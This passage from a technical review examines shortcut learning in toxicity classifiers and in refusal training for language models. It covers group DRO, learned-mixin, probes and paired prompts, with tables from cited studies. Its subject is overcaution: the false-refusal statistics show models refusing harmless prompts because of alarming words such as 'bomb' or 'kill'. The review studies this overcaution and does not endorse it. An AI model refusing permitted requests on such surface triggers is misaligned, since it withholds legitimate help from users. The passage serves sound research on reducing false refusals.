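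Noise is a weakness of group DRO in other experiments too. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that when labels in MultiNLI were flipped at random, group DRO kept less of its worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, which learns the groups during training. Just Train Twice did poorly even with few errors. Theory is far behind practice here, as *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses group DRO with corrupted labels only for a single artificial neuron.

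A small set of carefully checked examples helps a lot when many of the other labels are wrong. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data that their method reweights, but did not alter the set that has group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, because nearly all mislabelled examples from the small groups ended up with weights close to zero. A developer with a limited budget should therefore check a few hundred prompts in each group before correcting the rest of the data.

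### Wrong or missing groups

The group labels can also be wrong, or the groups can be badly chosen. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that translates easily to refusals. A developer has two sources of prompts and treats each as a group. Half the prompts in each source contain a trigger. The table gives the share of harmful prompts.

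| Source | With a trigger | Without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 0% |

In both sources, harm is 50 percentage points more common among prompts with a trigger than among prompts without one. Any weighting of the two sources preserves that difference, so group DRO cannot remove the shortcut. Upweighting the second source gives more weight to harmless prompts with a trigger, but also to harmless prompts without one, which support the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues solve this by letting the weights vary within each group too.

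Group robust optimization can work well enough with groups that are only roughly correct. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with lipstick as a stand-in for gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Last-layer retraining seems more sensitive to wrong group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in only 5% of the group labels were enough for a method that doesn't use them to do better on several datasets.

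With few group labels, group DRO loses much of its advantage. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes a variant that trains against the worst plausible group assignment of the unlabelled examples. This variant often beat group DRO when labels were scarce, but group DRO kept improving with more labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports that on Waterbirds, without background labels in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 73.1% for group DRO and 69.1% for ordinary training.

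A group with no examples is a more serious problem. If the toy dataset had no harmless prompts with a trigger, a model could refuse every prompt with a trigger and still have a low loss on the other three groups. The guarantee would cover every mixture of those three groups, but not "blow up a balloon". *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves more generally that either group DRO offers no gain over ordinary training, or leaving out some group allows a solution that does worse on that group than ordinary training.

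The only real remedy is to find or write examples of the missing group, though it may not take many. The skin dataset had no images of malignant lesions with a patch, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant images for the retraining stage. Accuracy on malignant images with patches rose from 65.0% to 98.6%.

### Groups that are harder by nature

Some groups have a high loss because nobody could predict their labels well. Suppose one group cannot get below a loss of 0.6. Group DRO will move almost all the weight to it, and the objective will not improve if another group's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The guarantee still holds, but a limit of 0.6 on the loss for every mixture of groups is of little use.

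*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) addresses this problem for groups with different information, such as patients who have had different medical tests. It replaces each group's loss with its excess loss, the loss minus the lowest loss the model could reach on that group. A group that cannot improve then has an excess loss of zero and no longer attracts weight.

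This remedy does not help with the toy groups. Every prompt in such a group has the same label, so a model for that group alone could reach zero loss by always giving the same answer, and subtracting zero changes nothing. The difficulty is telling the groups apart, because harmful and harmless prompts can have the same wording and differ only in what the user intends.

Suppose that 90 of the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger are indistinguishable from 10 of the 25 harmless ones, and that the model gets all other prompts right. Of these 100 ambiguous prompts, 90% are harmful, so ordinary training would teach the model to refuse them with 90% probability. Ambiguous prompts make up 20% of the harmful group but 40% of the harmless group. Group DRO equalizes the losses of the two groups, which lowers the probability of refusing the ambiguous prompts to 38%.

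Whether that is acceptable depends on what the prompts ask for, which the objective does not reflect. A developer who considers compliance with a harmful request worse than a false refusal can multiply the losses of the harmful groups by a constant. A factor of 4 would raise the probability of refusing the ambiguous prompts to 62%, and returning it to 90% would take a factor of about 44.

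## How well did these methods work on toxicity classifiers?

Debiasing worked less well on toxicity classifiers than on natural language inference. Most methods reduced one kind of error but increased another, and in one study correcting the labels helped more than changing the training. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) also conclude in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that the results fell short of expectations, and they attribute this to the subjectivity of the task.

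### Why toxicity is the closest precedent for refusal

In natural language inference, a sentence pair normally has one correct label, and most shortcuts come from the habits of crowd workers. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) points out that toxicity differs in both respects. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, because the answer depends on context. Certain words are also linked to abuse outside the dataset, since people swear when they insult each other.

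Refusal has both features. People disagree about which chemistry questions a model should answer, and the word "bomb" is real evidence of harm.

Data collection can make the link stronger than it is in real life. According to Garg and colleagues, at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so researchers often search for hateful words or topics that attract abuse. A developer who collects harmful prompts by keyword would create the same problem.

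Röttger and colleagues modelled XSTest on tests like those in *HateCheck* (2020), which has 18 tests with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

### A shortcut-only model for tweets

Zhou and colleagues used 86,000 English tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. They sorted the triggers into three classes:

- identity words that are not offensive in themselves, such as "gay" or "Muslim"
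- slurs and other possibly offensive words for minorities
- swear words that don't refer to any group

Their shortcut-only model was a simple classifier that counted the triggers in each tweet. They used the learned-mixin to train the main model, RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT. They trained one version against swear words and another against all three classes.

They did not train separate versions against identity words or slurs, because shortcut-only models for those classes reached only 63% and 67% accuracy. Always answering "harmless" would also get about 63%, so identity words alone were almost useless for predicting the label. Each class appears in only about 4% of the training tweets, so a trigger can cause many false positives in the tweets that contain it and still be too rare for a useful shortcut-only model.

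The table gives the results, including those for models trained on only a third of the data. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that the classifier calls toxic.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives, identity words | False positives, slurs | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.21% | 10.24% | 85.71% | 64.72% |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.65% | 13.99% | 85.71% | 43.74% |
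| Learned-mixin, all triggers | 90.44% | 11.15% | 71.43% | 44.55% |
| Random third | 94.07% | 9.33% | 83.33% | 67.15% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 93.86% | 11.26% | 85.71% | 67.97% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.33% | 7.39% | 85.71% | 64.39% |
| Hard third | 94.50% | 6.26% | 85.71% | 61.95% |
| Easy third | 94.00% | 5.92% | 83.33% | 60.33% |

The version trained against swear words had a false positive rate 21 points lower on tweets that contain them. But its accuracy fell by 4.6 points, and its false positive rate on identity words rose from 10.24% to 13.99%. A likely reason is that the main model compensated by relying more on other triggers. The other version's improvement on slurs is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a test set with only 14 harmless tweets in that class, in which case the improvement amounts to two tweets.

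The swear-word version also missed more toxic tweets. On tweets with swear words, it made fewer false positives than after ordinary training, but its F1 score, which counts both false positives and missed toxic tweets, fell from 97.3 to 87.9. These scores imply that it missed about 20% of the toxic tweets in this group, compared with at most about 5% after ordinary training.

When Zhou and colleagues put the shortcut-only model back into the ensemble at test time, accuracy returned to about 94.2%. The main model had therefore learned the rest of the task well and lacked only the evidence from the triggers. Restoring that evidence would probably also bring back many of the false positives.

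The learned-mixin did help on a set of 3,000 handwritten sentences. The toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", contain almost no swear words. Models trained with the learned-mixin detected more of them than ordinarily trained models did, although every model did poorly.

On a second set of tweets, which other researchers had collected by searching for hateful terms, false positives rose for identity words and swear words and fell for slurs. But these test groups were so small that each change could have come from a single tweet.

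### Filtering and relabeling the data

The last five rows of the table are for models trained on a third of the tweets. AFLite repeatedly discards examples that simple classifiers get right. The ambiguous, hard and easy thirds come from a method that tracks a model's confidence in each example's label during training and how much that confidence varies.

Training on the hard third of the data lowered false positives on identity words to 6.26% without reducing accuracy, but it barely helped with swear words. The correlation between swear words and toxicity was still 0.58 in that third, compared with 0.67 in the full data.

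The result for the easy third is harder to explain. Triggers predicted toxicity more strongly there than in the full data, yet the model trained on it produced the fewest false positives on identity words. So we can't reliably predict how a model will behave from whether a correlation in its training data was weakened. Zhou and colleagues also found many annotation errors in the test set, and suspect that these distort the comparison.

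The researchers then tried correcting labels. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless tweets in African American English, partly because annotators do too. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite tweets in this dialect that were labeled toxic as white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This relabeled 954 of 8,260 tweets. In a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes on average.

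A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.69% of harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 16.84% after ordinary training, 16.07% with the learned-mixin and 13.71% with the hard third. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the gap between how often it flagged tweets by African American and white authors was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 after ordinary training and 5.1 with the learned-mixin.

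This is good evidence that wrong labels cause part of the problem, but only for dialect. Rewriting a tweet in another dialect should not change whether it is toxic, but replacing an identity word or a slur can change its meaning. Zhou and colleagues did not test relabeling against triggers, and they warn against using their automatic rewriting in real systems.

### Hiding words from the classifier

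Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, tested a different method on the same tweets. It trains three networks together:

1. A generator selects a few words from the tweet and hides the rest.
2. A first predictor judges toxicity from the selected words.
3. A second predictor sees the same words and is also told which class of trigger the tweet contains.

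If the second predictor does better than the first, the selected words must relate to toxicity differently in different classes of tweet. Training penalizes the generator for this, so it should learn to select words whose relation to toxicity is the same in every class. After training, the classifier consists of the generator and the first predictor.

With RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, false positives on identity words fell from 8.4% to 3.4%, and the overall F1 score fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. False positives on swear words fell only from 63.4% to 61.1%, or to 57.9% in a version that used dialects instead of trigger classes. The learned-mixin against swear words had removed far more of these errors, but it had also lowered F1 from 92.3 to 85.6.

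On tweets with identity words, F1 fell from 90.1 to 85.5 despite the lower false positive rate, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. Part of the improvement may come from how Chuang and colleagues chose the final model. Among versions with a good enough F1 score on the development set, they picked the one with the fewest false positives. They describe this rule only for their own method.

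They also tried deleting every listed trigger from the tweets before training and testing. This raised false positives on identity words from 8.4% to 18.3%. They suggest that no list can include every word that carries the bias. Deletion also removes context, so the classifier may rate a sentence about a minority as more hostile when the words identifying the group are missing.

### Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments

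The most widely used test of group robustness for toxicity is the version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. This version has about 450,000 comments on online articles, and at least ten crowd workers rated each one.

The groups combine two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. These 16 groups leave out comments that mention none of the identities, and they overlap because a comment can mention several. Group DRO normally needs groups that don't overlap, so Koh and colleagues trained with either the two labels alone or the four combinations of label and whether the comment mentions a Black identity.

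| Training | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst of the 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | Label and Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | Label and Black identity | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from balancing toxic and harmless comments, without any information about identities. Group DRO with four groups added another 0.9 points, which is less than its variation between runs.

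This makes the improvement less relevant to shortcuts than it looks. Ordinary training misses many toxic comments, which are a minority of the data. Its accuracy was only 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions, one of its weakest groups. Balancing the labels makes the classifier more likely to call any comment toxic, which raises accuracy on such groups. Average accuracy also fell, so the classifier must have flagged more harmless comments too.

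The classifier trained with group DRO by label still wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 24% of those that mention LGBTQ people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. So worst-group accuracy can rise by 13 points while the false positives that motivated the work remain. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this measure treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

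Label errors could reduce the improvement. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, cite studies suggesting that wrong labels can severely weaken many methods against shortcuts, whether or not they use group labels. Comments that annotators disagree about should cause similar trouble because, like mislabeled comments, they keep a high loss.

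A developer may not need people to label the identities. In *UNMASK*, a language model writes short programs that detect possible shortcuts, and these programs define the groups. Retraining the last layer with these groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of retraining with human labels.

Methods also perform differently on different datasets. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that balancing groups and labels reduced bias in 75% of cases on one toxicity dataset and 58% on Civil Comments. Another method reduced religious bias in every model on the first dataset but gender bias in none, and the results on Civil Comments were nearly the opposite. The only method that reduced bias in every case was adding copies of the training texts with the identity words swapped.

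### Comments that mention two identities

Group DRO limits the loss on any mixture of its training groups, but the classifier can still do much worse on some of the comments in a group than on the group as a whole. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested this with groups defined by pairs of identities, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and with two labels each they add 56 groups to the original 16, for a total of 72.

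The table includes the paper's own method, which gives more weight to high-loss examples only if simple features can identify them. This makes it harder for the method to put extra weight on mislabeled comments.

| Method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Balancing the labels | 67.7% | 61.9% |
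| Just Train Twice | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% |

Every method's lowest group accuracy was worse across the 72 groups than across the original 16. This was almost inevitable, because the 72 include the 16, so the lowest accuracy could not rise, and small groups can have low accuracy by chance. But the robust methods lost more (8.9 points for Just Train Twice and 7.0 for group DRO) than ordinary training did (4.4), so they kept most, but not all, of their advantage over it. Balancing the labels alone came within about a point of group DRO.

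### Calibration and abstention

Moderation systems often act on a classifier's score rather than just its label, for example by automatically removing comments with very high scores and sending uncertain ones to a human. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested how reweighting and group DRO affect such a system, using DistilBERT (a small version of BERT) and 200,000 comments from Civil Comments.

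Surana used two ranking measures, each comparing a toxic comment with a harmless one when only one of them mentions an identity. The first is the chance that the toxic comment gets a higher score when the harmless one mentions the identity. The second is the same chance when the toxic one mentions it. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual rates of toxicity. The table covers comments that mention white people, one of the groups with the worst results.

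| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, no identity, ranked above harmless, identity | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Toxic, identity, ranked above harmless, no identity | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error without an identity | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional calibration error with the identity | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments with a score above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

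Both methods improved the first ranking for all eight identities, and reweighting did best for seven of them. But the second ranking got worse for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it. The methods changed how the classifier ranked comments that mention an identity against other comments, but it got no better at separating toxic from harmless comments that mention the same identity.

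Reweighting widened the calibration gap for every identity. It lowered the scores of most harmless comments but pushed a few close to 1, including a statement about how often police shoot white and Black people. With an ordinarily trained classifier, a system that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.99 would not have made these mistakes.

Group DRO made the gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but mainly by making the scores less reliable for comments that mention no identity. The total error for each identity, which is its gap plus the error on those comments, rose for seven of the eight identities.

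Surana then let the classifier abstain when its confidence was low. After ordinary training, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when it abstained on the 30% of comments it was least certain about. However, the error rate for comments that mention white people was still 11 percentage points higher than for comments that mention no identity group, because the classifier was confident in many of its errors. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more often.

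This last result may not be typical of group DRO. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports the opposite, that abstaining improved both average and worst-group accuracy for models trained with group DRO. In Surana's experiment, comments that mentioned no identity kept 83% of the group weight, so training hardly focused on comments that mentioned one. Some identity groups were also very small, and one had only 83 test comments.

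Group DRO still ranked comments well overall, so its main problem may have been that its scores were too high by a roughly constant amount. If so, subtracting a constant from the log-odds could make low confidence a useful sign of error again. Surana did not report trying this, but did try dividing the log-odds by a temperature, which cannot correct a constant shift.

### Which failures to expect with refusals

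In refusal training, a model taught not to rely on the words "bomb" or "kill" would probably miss some harmful prompts where those words are real evidence of harm, as the learned-mixin model missed toxic tweets with swear words. Teaching the model to rely less on one kind of trigger could also make it rely more on another, such as the phrase "create a video".

Combinations of triggers are likely to cause problems too. A prompt might mention a weapon, a child and a video game, and a developer cannot collect enough examples of every combination. Balancing the groups for each single trigger would not guarantee good results on such prompts.

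Contested labels may be less of a problem in refusal training than in tweet datasets. A developer can write a policy and check the answers against it, whereas tweet labels depend on annotators who may see only the text. But the policy will not settle every borderline prompt, so the developer should check the labels of those prompts first.

Poor calibration would directly affect a separate classifier that blocks prompts scoring above a threshold. A chat model has no such threshold, but its refusal probability still determines how often a sampled answer is a refusal. The closest it can come to abstaining is asking the user to clarify, which would help little with prompts it confidently misjudges.

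The failure to improve rankings within a group would matter most. Suppose debiasing only lowers the weight of "blow up" in the toy dataset from 2.89 to zero. The log-odds of harm then fall by 2.89 for both "blow up a balloon" and "blow up a bridge". The model refuses fewer harmless prompts, but it is no better at telling the two requests apart. A developer can detect this by comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same trigger.

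## How could a shortcut-only model and groups be built for refusal data?

In natural language inference, researchers could build a shortcut-only model by hiding the premise and assign groups by searching the hypothesis for a negation. Neither step is as easy with refusal data, because no fixed part of a prompt holds the user's intent, so developers have to find other ways to build the model and the groups.

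### A word-count classifier

The simplest candidate for a shortcut-only model is a logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained one on 10,000 Quora questions to predict from the prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. It was right on 73.9% of 985 other Quora questions, compared with 75.9% for BERT. ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions in this test set and 53% of the provocative ones, so always predicting that ChatGPT would answer would have been right about 69% of the time. The best predictors of refusal included "trump", "girls", "muslims" and "stupid", which a handwritten list of violent words would have missed.

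On typical safety data, a simple classifier that uses only single words and word pairs does much better. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined sets of harmful prompts with sets of ordinary instructions or questions. The classifier's accuracy was 84–100%, and above 95% for most combinations. It probably did better because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, while the Quora questions all came from one.

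The shortcut-only model's vocabulary should contain only words that the developer considers triggers. A classifier that counts every word can learn too much of the task. If it counts "a balloon" as well as "blow up", it gives "blow up a balloon" only a 15% probability of harm. In a product of experts, that prompt then pushes the main model toward compliance with a strength of 0.15, compared with 0.95 when the shortcut-only model counts only the trigger. The main model would learn little about balloons, and what the shortcut-only model had learned about them would be lost when the developer discarded it.

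A statistic can suggest candidates for the list. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, used local mutual information, which for a word *w* and a label *y* is

p(*w*, *y*) × log(p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*))

For the trigger and the harmful label in the toy dataset, this statistic is 0.45 × ln(0.947 / 0.5), or 0.29. A word that occurs in only 10 of the 1,000 prompts, all harmful, scores 0.007, so rare triggers rank low. Tasawong and colleagues applied the statistic to the training data of WildGuard, a guard model (a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers). The five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can", because harmless prompts in those data are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. A list of alarming words would miss this shortcut.

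Word counts also miss word order and most framing, such as a request presented as a scene in a novel. To check that the classifier has not learned harmfulness, a developer can test it on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share their alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a word-count classifier on some types of XSTest prompt and got an AUC of 0.679 on the others. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A shortcut-only model with a much higher AUC on XSTest has probably learned something about harm itself. But a useless model would score 0.5, so the developer should also check that the classifier does well on ordinary held-out prompts.

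### A small or briefly trained language model

A weak language model doesn't need a list, and it can learn phrasing and topic as well as words. It will mostly learn shortcuts that are easy and common, so it may miss a trigger that occurs in only a handful of prompts. The developer also can't directly see which shortcuts it has learned.

The main danger is that the shortcut-only (weak) model learns to recognize harm. A pretrained model may need very little training for that. Tsatsos trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and no chat training. With fewer than 450 XSTest prompts as training data, the probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt that were not in that data. If the weak model can also recognize harm, the main model gets little training signal to learn it. In natural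 language inference, Sanh and colleagues saw the main model fall below chance when the weak model was too capable.

Wang and colleagues got different results with probes trained on more typical data, a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. These probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same sources, but they flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The two studies used different models, which makes the comparison loose, but the training data probably explain much of the difference. In XSTest, alarming words don't reveal the label, so a probe has to use something else. A briefly trained model is therefore a reasonable shortcut-only model for a crude mix of data, but a risky one if the mix already contains many borderline prompts.

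Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on phrasing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the prompts to remove the typical phrasing, this share rose to 83–100%. A shortcut-only model should flag the bread question, even though a harm detector should not, because flagging it means that the model relies on form.

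Another check is to delete the most predictive words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, this lowered the AUC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, so they ranked most harmless prompts above harmful ones. A candidate whose AUC stays high after the deletion is using more than words.

### A model with the intent hidden

The closest parallel to hiding the premise is to hide the part of the prompt that reveals the user's intent. "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a bridge?" both become "How do I blow up [hidden]?" A model trained on the masked prompts cannot distinguish the two, but it can still learn from the trigger and the phrasing around it.

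Deciding which words to hide is difficult because the intent may lie in the object, in a stated purpose or in the alarming word itself. If another language model does the masking, it may hide more words in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and the number of gaps would then reveal the label. A developer can check for such leaks by masking pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. The AUC on those pairs should be close to 0.5.

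Tasawong and colleagues used a cruder mask, shuffling the words of each prompt. Shuffling keeps "balloon" in the input, so it has the same drawback as counting every word, and a short prompt often keeps its meaning. They subtracted WildGuard's output on the shuffled prompt from its output on the original, scaling the subtraction by the share of words associated with harm. The share of flagged prompts that were really harmful rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The shuffled words evidently carried real evidence of harm as well as the shortcut.

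### Why a plain product would overcompensate

The product of experts assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent among prompts with the same label. Refusal data violate this assumption because harmful prompts that contain "kill" tend to mention a person, while harmless prompts that contain it tend to mention a computer process or a game character.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that are called spurious. An irrelevant feature, such as a director's name in a film review, could change without affecting the label. The second kind, such as a negation in natural language inference, is necessary but not sufficient for the label. Removing the negation would probably change the label, but adding one to another example would not reliably produce that label. Alarming words are usually of this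 second kind. Replacing "kill" with "visit" in "How do I kill my neighbor?" makes the request harmless, but putting "kill" into a question about a Python process does not make it harmful. The word's effect depends on its context, but a shortcut-only model that uses only the trigger gives it the same log-odds everywhere.

In a plain product, the main model therefore overcompensates, as with the video game prompts earlier, and complies too readily with the harmful ones. The learned-mixin can avoid this by giving the shortcut-only model a factor of zero on video game prompts and a factor near 1 on blunt requests elsewhere. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a task where a model answers questions about pictures and the shortcut is the question type. The factor tended to be higher where the shortcut-only model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77. On a test where the typical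 answers had changed, the learned-mixin scored 48.69%, against 39.93% for the plain product and 39.18% for ordinary training.

The case for the learned-mixin is still weaker in practice than in theory. The data don't force the factor to zero on video game prompts, because the main model can fit them with any factor by adjusting its own log-odds. The entropy penalty also needs tuning. A developer could tune it on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts with the same triggers, as long as the final test uses different ones.

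### Assigning the groups

The easiest way to form groups is to search each prompt for triggers from a list and combine the result with the prompt's harm label. This gives the same four groups as in the toy dataset. A developer can write the list by hand, compute it as Tasawong and colleagues did, or extract it with a language model. Xue and colleagues also take their triggers from the harmful training prompts. The group of harmless prompts with triggers may be nearly empty. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fills such gaps with a grid that pairs alarming words with harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games or "morphine" in academic chemistry.

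Pairing similar prompts avoids the need for a complete list of triggers. For each harmful prompt in a guard model's training data, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds a harmless one that keeps the topic and, where possible, the sensitive words, and changes only the intent. Any trigger that both prompts share is then equally common under both labels, whether or not it was listed.

Such pairs are hard to write well. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs generated with Claude Opus 4.6. The harmless prompts could not openly ask about preventing harm, because models recognize those requests as safe and almost never refuse them. With more ambiguous wording, models refused about 18–20% of the harmless prompts. A generator may also introduce a new shortcut, such as the word "educational" in every harmless prompt. Training a word-count classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest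 would detect such a shortcut.

Even in a good pair, changing the label while keeping the trigger requires changing other words, and those words may cause errors for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues show that this effect can be large, with RoBERTa-large right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails but on 93.6% of similar examples from MultiNLI. A high error rate on rewritten prompts therefore does not prove that the trigger caused the errors.

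A judge model can supply missing harm labels, but its errors may follow the same triggers. Tasawong and colleagues tested six guard models, including WildGuard. On XSTest, 98.4% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged were harmful, compared with 39.9% on OR-Bench, a larger test for false refusals. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench contain more of the words associated with harm in WildGuard's training data (30%, compared with 13% in XSTest). Newer judges may do better. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags only 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but XSTest was also the easier test for WildGuard.

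Judging answers introduces other errors. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of refusals, and a guard model found 84%. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two training sets for guard models and found that refusals of harmful prompts were labelled harmless in all 10,651 cases in one set and all but 114 of 19,750 in the other. A guard trained on such data may learn to pass a harmful answer that contains an apology.

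A developer can also compare a weak model with a strong one. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) treats similar accuracy as a warning that the data contain a shortcut. On coloured digits, a simple linear classifier's accuracy came within 0.029 of a deep network's. For individual prompts, disagreement between the models is more useful. In the version of the toy dataset with ten wrong labels, the trigger rule contradicts the label on 75 prompts. A strong model that judges intent correctly, and has not trained on these prompts, agrees with the label on 65 of them, which are the real exceptions. It agrees with the trigger rule on the other ten, so those labels need checking. This comparison fails if the strong model has learned the same triggers in its own safety training.

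### How label errors spoil the smallest group

If a judge mislabels 2% of the prompts in each group of the toy dataset, nine of the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger end up among the 25 harmless ones and make up 27% of that group. On average, half a harmless prompt moves into the harmful group and makes up about 0.1% of it.

The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for group DRO, with a model that recognizes intent perfectly but learns from the wrong labels.

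| Wrong harm labels | Harmful prompts moved into the harmless group | Share of that group | Plainly harmful prompts with a trigger that the model learns to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 15% | 21% |
| 2% | 9 | 27% | 29% |
| 5% | 22.5 | 49% | 38% |
| 10% | 45 | 67% | 43% |

Real guard models can do worse than the last row. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, missed 18.2% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. At that rate, 82 harmful prompts would join the 25 harmless ones and make up at least three quarters of the group. WildGuard missed 0.8%, so about four would join, but it would also remove most of the harmless prompts. If its OR-Bench test used all 1,319 harmless prompts in the benchmark's hard set, it flagged about 77% of them, which would leave about 6 of the 25.

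The errors collect in a small group, so correcting them takes little work. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a developer who reads the 34 or so prompts in that group will find the nine harmful ones. It takes longer to find the harmless prompts that a judge like WildGuard has removed, because they are scattered among hundreds of harmful ones.

### Groups built around the same request

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, come closest to building such groups for refusal training. They target a shortcut based on the style of a request. A model trained to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction or academic research may learn to refuse anything in those styles.

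Wu and colleagues took 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones and rewrote each in the same seven styles, such as a thriller novel, a thesis or a role-play in which the model has no rules. Each harmful request also appears in two direct versions. All versions of one request form a group, so the style varies within a group but the label doesn't. In group DRO, by contrast, each group combines one label with one shortcut value. The training answer repeats the plain request and then gives the original model's response to it, so they did not have to label every version.

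Two extra losses use the groups. At the start of the response, a score compares the model's preference for openings such as "I'm sorry" with its preference for openings such as "Sure". Positive scores lean toward refusal. For each group, training samples three versions and computes:

1. a consistency loss, the variance of the three scores
2. an anchor loss, the amount by which their average falls short of +5 for a harmful request or −5 for a harmless one

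If three versions of a harmful request score 6, 4 and −1, the average is 3, the consistency loss is 8.67 and the anchor loss is 2. Training adds 0.3 times the sum of these two losses to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The anchor loss is needed to push the model toward refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones, because the consistency loss alone would be zero even for a model that refused every version of a harmless request equally firmly.

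The results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, fit this reasoning. The model originally refused 25.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. After fine-tuning on the rewritten requests without the extra losses, it refused 69.7%. It refused 74.5% with only the consistency loss added, 48.7% with only the anchor loss, and 17.4% with both. The table compares three models before and after training with both losses.

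| Model | OR-Bench false refusals, before | After | XSTest false refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.7% | 17.4% | 10.68% | 16.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 38.9% | 14.41% | 12.86% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1% | 28.5% | 13.33% | 11.44% |

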